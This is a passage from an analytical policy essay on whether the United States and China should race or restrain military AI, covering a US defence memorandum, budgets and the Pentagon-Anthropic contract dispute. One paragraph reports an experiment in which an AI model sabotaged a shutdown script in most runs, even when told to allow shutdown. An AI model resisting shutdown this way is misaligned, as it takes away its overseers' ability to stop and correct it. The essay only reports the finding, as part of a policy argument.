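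Supporters of limits concede much of this. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, writes in his reply to Sisson that military AI is hard to distinguish from civilian AI and from weapons without AI. But most of the joint proposals limit actions, which do not need to be counted. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Her co-author Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, would also forbid AI from deciding independently whether to use nuclear weapons. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, want leading states and companies to form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable through watermarks or distinct hardware. Companies would have a commercial reason to join, because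 governments would buy from members and could exclude others from their markets.

Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also weakens this premise. They write that computing time, talent and electricity are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings", yet they want strict controls on such inputs, including chips already in circulation. The two positions are compatible because denying chips to a rival is easier than verifying what it makes at home, but better tracking would help with both.

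The second premise is that China is behind in frontier models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. This is a strong objection to a pause only the United States observes, but a much weaker one to a pause both sides keep. It hardly applies to a ban on autonomous attacks against nuclear command systems, because such a ban would slow nobody's research. The sceptics themselves cite estimates that the West's hold over key technologies will weaken by half in five to ten years, which would leave the United States with less to bargain with later.

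Chinese participants in the Brookings talks do not accept that restraint is a trick to help China. Sun wants Washington and Beijing to agree on forbidden uses and to slow what he calls an "intelligentized arms race" by giving notice of deployments, reporting after operations and running joint crisis simulations. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, says the two countries share a special responsibility but that their rivalry seriously hinders cooperation. Because these are scholars' views and neither government has endorsed the latest joint proposals, they are weak evidence of what Beijing would do.

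The third premise is that Beijing would cheat. Dodge and Hochberg argue that American courts and institutions would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's record. In the worked case, if B is certain to cheat, the expected loss from pausing rises to 27.2, almost twice the loss from racing. On this premise, pausing is therefore the worse choice unless inspectors can catch cheating much faster.

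One argument for restraint is that arms control has never required trust. RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) points to the 1970s, when Washington and Moscow limited nuclear weapons because both considered unlimited competition more dangerous. This example shows that adversaries can reach an agreement, but not that both will keep it.

Kahl proposes starting with "no-regrets" measures, which are worth taking even if China cheats, because the United States would then be about where it started. He suggests exchanging testing principles without sharing code, giving notice of exercises with drone swarms, and agreeing on ways to prove that a message on a crisis line is not an AI-generated fake. Jiang adds that the two countries need a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy.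 However, Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited by AsiaOne, doubts the value of a military hotline because Chinese officers will not talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days.

The sceptical papers also leave a risk out of their comparison. Dodge and Hochberg describe an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. They conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is extremely important. Yet when they recommend maximum speed, they do not weigh the chance that a faster American programme would cause an accident.

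### Disputes over evidence and disputes over values

Some evaluators disagree because they read the evidence differently. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the uncertain one before artificial general intelligence arrives, when states are most likely to misjudge each other, and that a faster and more transparent race might shorten it. Miles Brundage replies that speed is the danger, because competitors already cut corners on safety and the consequences grow as AI becomes more capable. Evidence could in principle decide between them. Brundage's case would weaken if companies under heavy competitive pressure turned out to test their models as thoroughly as others do, and Kreps's would weaken if those companies also hid more from their rivals.

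People who accept the same probabilities can also disagree because they judge the harms differently. Suppose two advisers agree on every probability in the worked case, but one rates the harm of falling behind at 40 and the other rates it at 100, the same as a serious accident. The first expects to lose 14 by racing and 12.7 by pausing, so recommends a pause. The second expects to lose 20 by racing and 21.2 by pausing, so recommends racing.

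Advisers may also differ over whose losses they count. Sisson starts from the harm that military AI could do to civilians and whole societies, while Dodge and Hochberg start from the struggle between the United States and China over how to organise the world. Advisers can also disagree about the burden of proof. Some want strong evidence of danger before they give up a lead, and others want strong evidence of safety before they let development continue.

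Many disputes over restraint combine disagreements about values and evidence. How bad it would be to live under Chinese dominance depends partly on values and partly on a forecast of what Beijing would do with its power. One way to separate the two is to ask what finding would change an adviser's recommendation. If an adviser who opposes a pause would accept one once inspectors had shown that they could find hidden chips, the disagreement is about evidence. It is about values if the adviser would still refuse because they consider any chance of Chinese dominance too high.

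## Whether national strategies default to armament

Critics of national AI strategies say that advisers rarely get to weigh restraint because it is seldom presented to them as an option. They argue that governments start by assuming their armed forces must adopt AI faster, and never compare that course with restraint on equal terms. This criticism is about how governments decide, so a large military budget does not prove it. A government could weigh both courses fairly and still choose to build.

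A fair comparison of armament and restraint would use the same estimates of a rival's behaviour for both, set out the risks of each, and leave leaders free to choose either. The critics have a strong case if officials consider the dangers of moving slowly but not those of moving fast, measure success only by speed, and demand justification only from people who want to slow a project. They have a weak case if a government has set conditions for halting a programme, decided against a weapon it could have built, or changed its military plans because of a negotiation. Governments keep some of this secret, so an omission from a public strategy is weaker evidence than an explicit order.

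### The American strategy of January 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the current US approach in a six-page memorandum of January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, describes the memorandum as one of three coordinated memoranda issued that day. Hegseth orders the department to "accelerate America's Military AI Dominance" by becoming an "AI-first" force. He calls the competition a race five times, including once "the AI arms race", but he names no rival country and does not estimate any rival's capabilities. A classified annex covers further projects and may contain more detail.

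The strategy starts with seven "pace-setting projects":

- **Warfighting:** Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and striking it. Ender's Foundry builds simulations.
- **Intelligence:** Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Project Grant is meant to replace "static postures" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure", which Hegseth does not explain.
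- **Office work:** GenAI.mil gives staff access to commercial models, and Enterprise Agents automates routine tasks.

Each project has a single leader, reports progress every month, and had six months to give its users a first demonstration. Hegseth also wants the military to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding. He asks officials to measure how fast they deploy AI, how much staff use it and how it affects missions, but does not ask them to count accidents or near misses.

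A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any non-statutory requirement. Hegseth's list of "blockers" to eliminate includes testing and certification as well as contracting and hiring. Some approvals are probably slow for no good reason, but he gives the board no criteria for distinguishing unnecessary paperwork from safety checks.

In the memorandum's one direct comparison of risks, Hegseth tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". He does not estimate either risk. He also compares fast and slow adoption by the United States alone, so the comparison does not cover a limit that both sides keep.

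The memorandum does not mention arms control, and it mentions diplomacy only once, in the title of a section of the president's AI Action Plan, which Hegseth cites in support of using allies' capabilities and investments. In the Department of War's press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, Under Secretary Emil Michael says, "Speed defines victory in the AI era." The public text fits the criticism closely.

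### China and Britain

In its October 2025 proposals for China's 2026–2030 five-year plan, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for an "intelligentized" military system, meaning one built around AI. It wanted faster development of unmanned intelligent combat forces and of defences against them. The committee presented stronger strategic deterrence as a way to keep the global balance stable. It also asked for laws and ethical rules on AI, but as part of civilian technology policy.

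China's detailed military doctrine is secret. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government wrote that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon" and admitted that Chinese forces lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. In this view, AI is a way to catch up, and China has little reason to accept a limit that would preserve the American lead. But Beijing sets out its arms control policy in separate white papers, most recently in November 2025. The lack of mutual limits in a plan for building up the armed forces is therefore weak evidence that Chinese leaders have not considered them.

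Britain's 2022 Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy covers both military adoption and arms control. Three of its four objectives are to prepare for AI, adopt it "at pace and scale" and strengthen the industry that supplies it. The fourth is to shape AI development around the world, including through arms control and ways to build confidence between states. In a companion policy, the Ministry of Defence opposed weapons that would work without meaningful human involvement. But British officials had already decided to adopt AI, and they discussed limits only on how to use it. The government's 2025 Strategic Defence Review put more weight on speed, calling for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons by 2027, with £1 billion of funding.

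### What the budgets show

For the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, the first time it had listed them separately. That was a little over 1% of the total defence request of about $1 trillion. For 2027, the administration requested about $1.5 trillion, including more than $50 billion, or more than 3%, for drones and autonomous warfare. Congress can change both requests, and they cover aircraft and boats as well as software. Even so, the increase weakens one argument against calling the competition an arms race, which rests on Paul Scharre's estimate that AI takes only about 1% of US defence spending.

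China's announced defence budget for 2026 is about 1.9 trillion yuan, or roughly $275 billion, an increase of 7%. The government does not publish the share that goes to AI. Britain plans to raise defence spending to 2.5% of national income from April 2027.

These totals show that governments are building, but not whether they considered an alternative. Spending on verification would better indicate whether they did. A government that saw mutual limits as a real option would fund the missing verification tools, such as chips that can report how much computing they do, before it needed them.

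### Planning for the worst case

One proposed cause of the bias toward armament is that military planners prepare for the most dangerous plausible rival instead of the most likely one. This is reasonable for a single planner, because underestimating an enemy can be disastrous. When both sides do it, each side's buildup can prompt the other to arm further.

Suppose states A and B each have 50 units of some capability, and each can estimate the other's strength only to within 20%. Both want parity, but each builds to match its highest plausible estimate of the other. A calculates that B could have as many as 60 units, so it builds to 60. B then builds to 72, A to 86 and B to 104. If both had planned for the most likely figure, they would have stayed at 50. The United States alone followed this pattern in its missile build-up of the late 1950s, when the Air Force believed Khrushchev's boasts.

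Worst-case planning, which always assumes that the rival will cheat, also favors racing over pausing under almost any other estimates. In the worked case of a mutual pause, pausing came out slightly ahead of racing, but far behind it once B was certain to cheat. The January memorandum does not show whether its drafters reasoned this way, because it contains no assessment of a rival.

### Who writes the options

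Defence ministries write most military AI strategies, and they can propose only measures they control. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, can order a drone programme but cannot sign a treaty with China, so a plan from his office will consist of things for the Pentagon to build, buy or deploy.

The US arrangement also concentrates decisions about speed in one office. Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has the task of accelerating AI, so he has little reason to recommend slowing it down. He receives the monthly progress reports and sets up the Barrier Removal Board. He also wrote the risk assessment against Anthropic when the company refused to lift two limits on its models.

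A president can get a different view from outside the Defense Department. Eisenhower extended the nuclear test moratorium in 1959 although the department objected. From 1961 until the State Department absorbed it in 1999, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency could argue for limits inside the government. The agency did not stop the nuclear build-up, so a second source of advice may be necessary for a fair comparison but does not guarantee restraint.

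### Industrial interests

Companies that sell AI to armed forces gain from faster adoption. The contract records that Biddle obtained show how closely the leading American laboratories work with the Pentagon. Hegseth's 30-day delivery rule favours suppliers that release new models often. He also writes that the department will draw on the "hundreds of billions" that private investors are putting into AI.

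Firms may also use the rivalry with China to resist regulation at home. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which officials and AI companies invoke national security to argue against rules. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said in 2025 that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation", not to adopt European-style regulation. This is good evidence that the argument is common, but weaker evidence that companies caused the military strategy. Hegseth had his own reasons to want speed, and armed forces bought new technology long before AI companies existed.

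Industry is also divided. Anthropic risked contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more to keep its limits. Four technology trade associations supported the company in court, as did employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Race language that fulfils itself

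In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge distinguished the dangers of an AI race from the dangers of talking about one. Talk of a race can discourage careful discussion of safety even if nobody is racing. It can also start a real race, because a government that hears its rival promise to win has a reason to speed up. They proposed describing AI as a shared project instead and asked researchers to challenge the race framing in public.

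A trust game shows when one country's talk of winning a race could lead a rival to race. Suppose China's leaders are 60% confident that the United States would keep to mutual restraint, and will hold back as long as their confidence is above 50%. They then read an American strategy about winning a race. If a government set on racing is three times as likely to publish such a strategy as one open to restraint, their confidence falls to 33% and they race. But officials also use race language to win money and support at home. If this means that a government set on racing is only 1.2 times as likely to publish the strategy, their confidence falls to 56% and they still hold back. Race language does the most damage when a rival takes it as a sincere plan, which is more likely with orders that have deadlines and funding than with a speech.

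There is little direct evidence that American rhetoric has changed Chinese military plans. China was already planning for intelligent warfare in 2019, and it had other reasons to, such as wanting to catch up. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could push China into one. That is more plausible for superintelligence, which they doubt China is racing toward yet.

Scharre objected to the term "arms race" because the competition did not meet the traditional definition. Heather Roff, a scholar of military ethics, argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2019 that AI is a collection of techniques with many uses, not a weapon, so the arms race frame turns scientific and commercial competition into a military contest. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), most scholars agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, though they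 accept that it could include one in military applications, and many prefer the term "technology race". "Arms race" is therefore least misleading for drones and targeting systems. It fits office software worst, although Hegseth's strategy treats both with the same wartime urgency.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how the department reacted when a supplier, not a rival state, asked for limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those terms in place, the department gave the company a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth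 up to $200 million. The limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the department used the model.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, exchanged draft contract language with Michael from December to March. In the January memorandum, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every AI contract within 180 days, which would prevent any supplier from setting such limits.

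At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it did not, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

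Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

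| Question | The Pentagon's case | Anthropic's case |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides how the military uses AI? | Elected leaders and the law; no company should have a veto | The department makes military decisions, but a company need not supply every use |
| Can the limits work? | The boundaries are unclear, and nobody can negotiate each use with a supplier | They had been in force for more than a year |
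| Could the supplier interfere? | It might disable or alter the model during an operation | It cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has it |
| Why these two uses? | The law already sets the limits | Claude is not reliable enough for lethal autonomy, and the law did not anticipate AI surveillance |

The Pentagon had reason to worry about depending on Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude had until recently been the only model authorised on classified systems. Michael also said that the company's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for permission to go beyond a limit. A commander under attack could not wait for that permission. In February, a senior official made a related argument to Axios, that Claude might unexpectedly block a legitimate task (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*,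 2026). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the Pentagon for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in California, finding that the government had unlawfully punished it for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. By then, the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a back door into its deployed models. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier but could not impose such broad penalties on this basis.

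The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law on September 25. The judges upheld the designation two to one, finding "ample support" for it, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the defence secretary's job. At the hearing in May, he had worried that the model might not work "in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic's victory in California did not remove the designation at issue in Washington because the two rulings concern different laws.

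On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The administration is divided over the company. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported in September that the Pentagon was standing by the ban after remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Other agencies have worked with Anthropic on Mythos, its model for finding security flaws.

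The dispute supports part of the criticism. In his risk assessment, Michael wrote that the danger from Anthropic grew when it insisted on terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law", so he counted a limit as a risk in itself. But the department negotiated for months, and its main objection was to a private company setting the limit. A government can reject a supplier's veto and still accept a similar rule from a treaty or its own parliament. According to Treasury Secretary Bessent, Trump agreed with Xi in November that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, a principle close to one of the limits Anthropic had defended.

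Anthropic's limits also did little to slow the Pentagon, which soon replaced Claude with other suppliers' models. Michael told Vincent that users of the targeting system Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster. He called relying on a single model a mistake and wanted to use several. When several suppliers compete, a company that holds back alone mostly loses the business.

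### The case for the strategies

Defenders of these strategies reply that rivals are already building military AI. China is planning for unmanned intelligent forces, and Russia has apparently already used a drone that picked its own target. They argue that a defence minister who waited for an agreement nobody had offered would be risking other people's lives.

Military strength can also prevent war. A state that could defeat an attack gives its rival less reason to start one, and may get better terms in negotiations. This justifies having enough strength to make an attack fail, but does not by itself justify seeking dominance, which a rival may fear is preparation for attacking it.

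Armed forces also restrain themselves through their own rules. The 2023 version of a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use, and lawyers check that new weapons are legal. These rules can delay or change a weapon regardless of what a rival does.

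The directive's weakness is that it is a departmental policy, not a law. The United States also conducts weapons reviews under its own policy, because it never ratified the 1977 treaty protocol that requires them. The Barrier Removal Board can waive non-statutory requirements, which would seem to include much of both policies, although Hegseth does not mention the directive and the law of war would still apply. The board could not waive a duty that Congress had made law. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, the House and Senate committees both included AI governance and teams to oversee models in their versions of the 2026 defence bill.

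Governments do not usually announce diplomacy in a military strategy. Eight months after Hegseth's memorandum, the same administration agreed to an AI dialogue with China. This is a good explanation for why the memorandum does not mention treaties, though Britain's example shows that a military strategy can mention them. It does not explain why the memorandum also leaves out accidents, which are a defence ministry's own responsibility.

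### Which parts of the criticism survive

The American strategy treats acceleration as its starting point. Its public text does not compare acceleration with mutual limits, and it has only one sentence, which is unsupported, on the risks of speed. A secret assessment could exist, but Hegseth's orders would still push officials toward acceleration, because he tells them to measure speed and gives a board the power to remove obstacles to it.

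The criticism is too broad to cover all national strategies. Britain discussed arms control within its military AI strategy, China publishes a separate policy on it, and the United States negotiates while building military AI. But these examples show governments adding talks or conditions to a build-up they had already chosen, not comparing restraint with armament on equal terms. The word "armament" also overstates what some programmes do. Two of Hegseth's seven projects are mainly about office work, for which mutual restraint between states would make little sense.

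The harm from not comparing armament with restraint depends on which game the states are in. In a prisoner's dilemma with no way to detect cheating, a government that compared the two fairly would usually still build. Ukraine and Russia are close to this position with small drones. In a trust game, a government that never examines restraint may race when holding back would have served it better. The omission is therefore most serious for AI in nuclear command and for frontier AI, where both sides could share the loss. A government could correct it with little effort by having officials outside the defence ministry prepare the case for a mutual limit, using the same intelligence and estimates as the case for speed.
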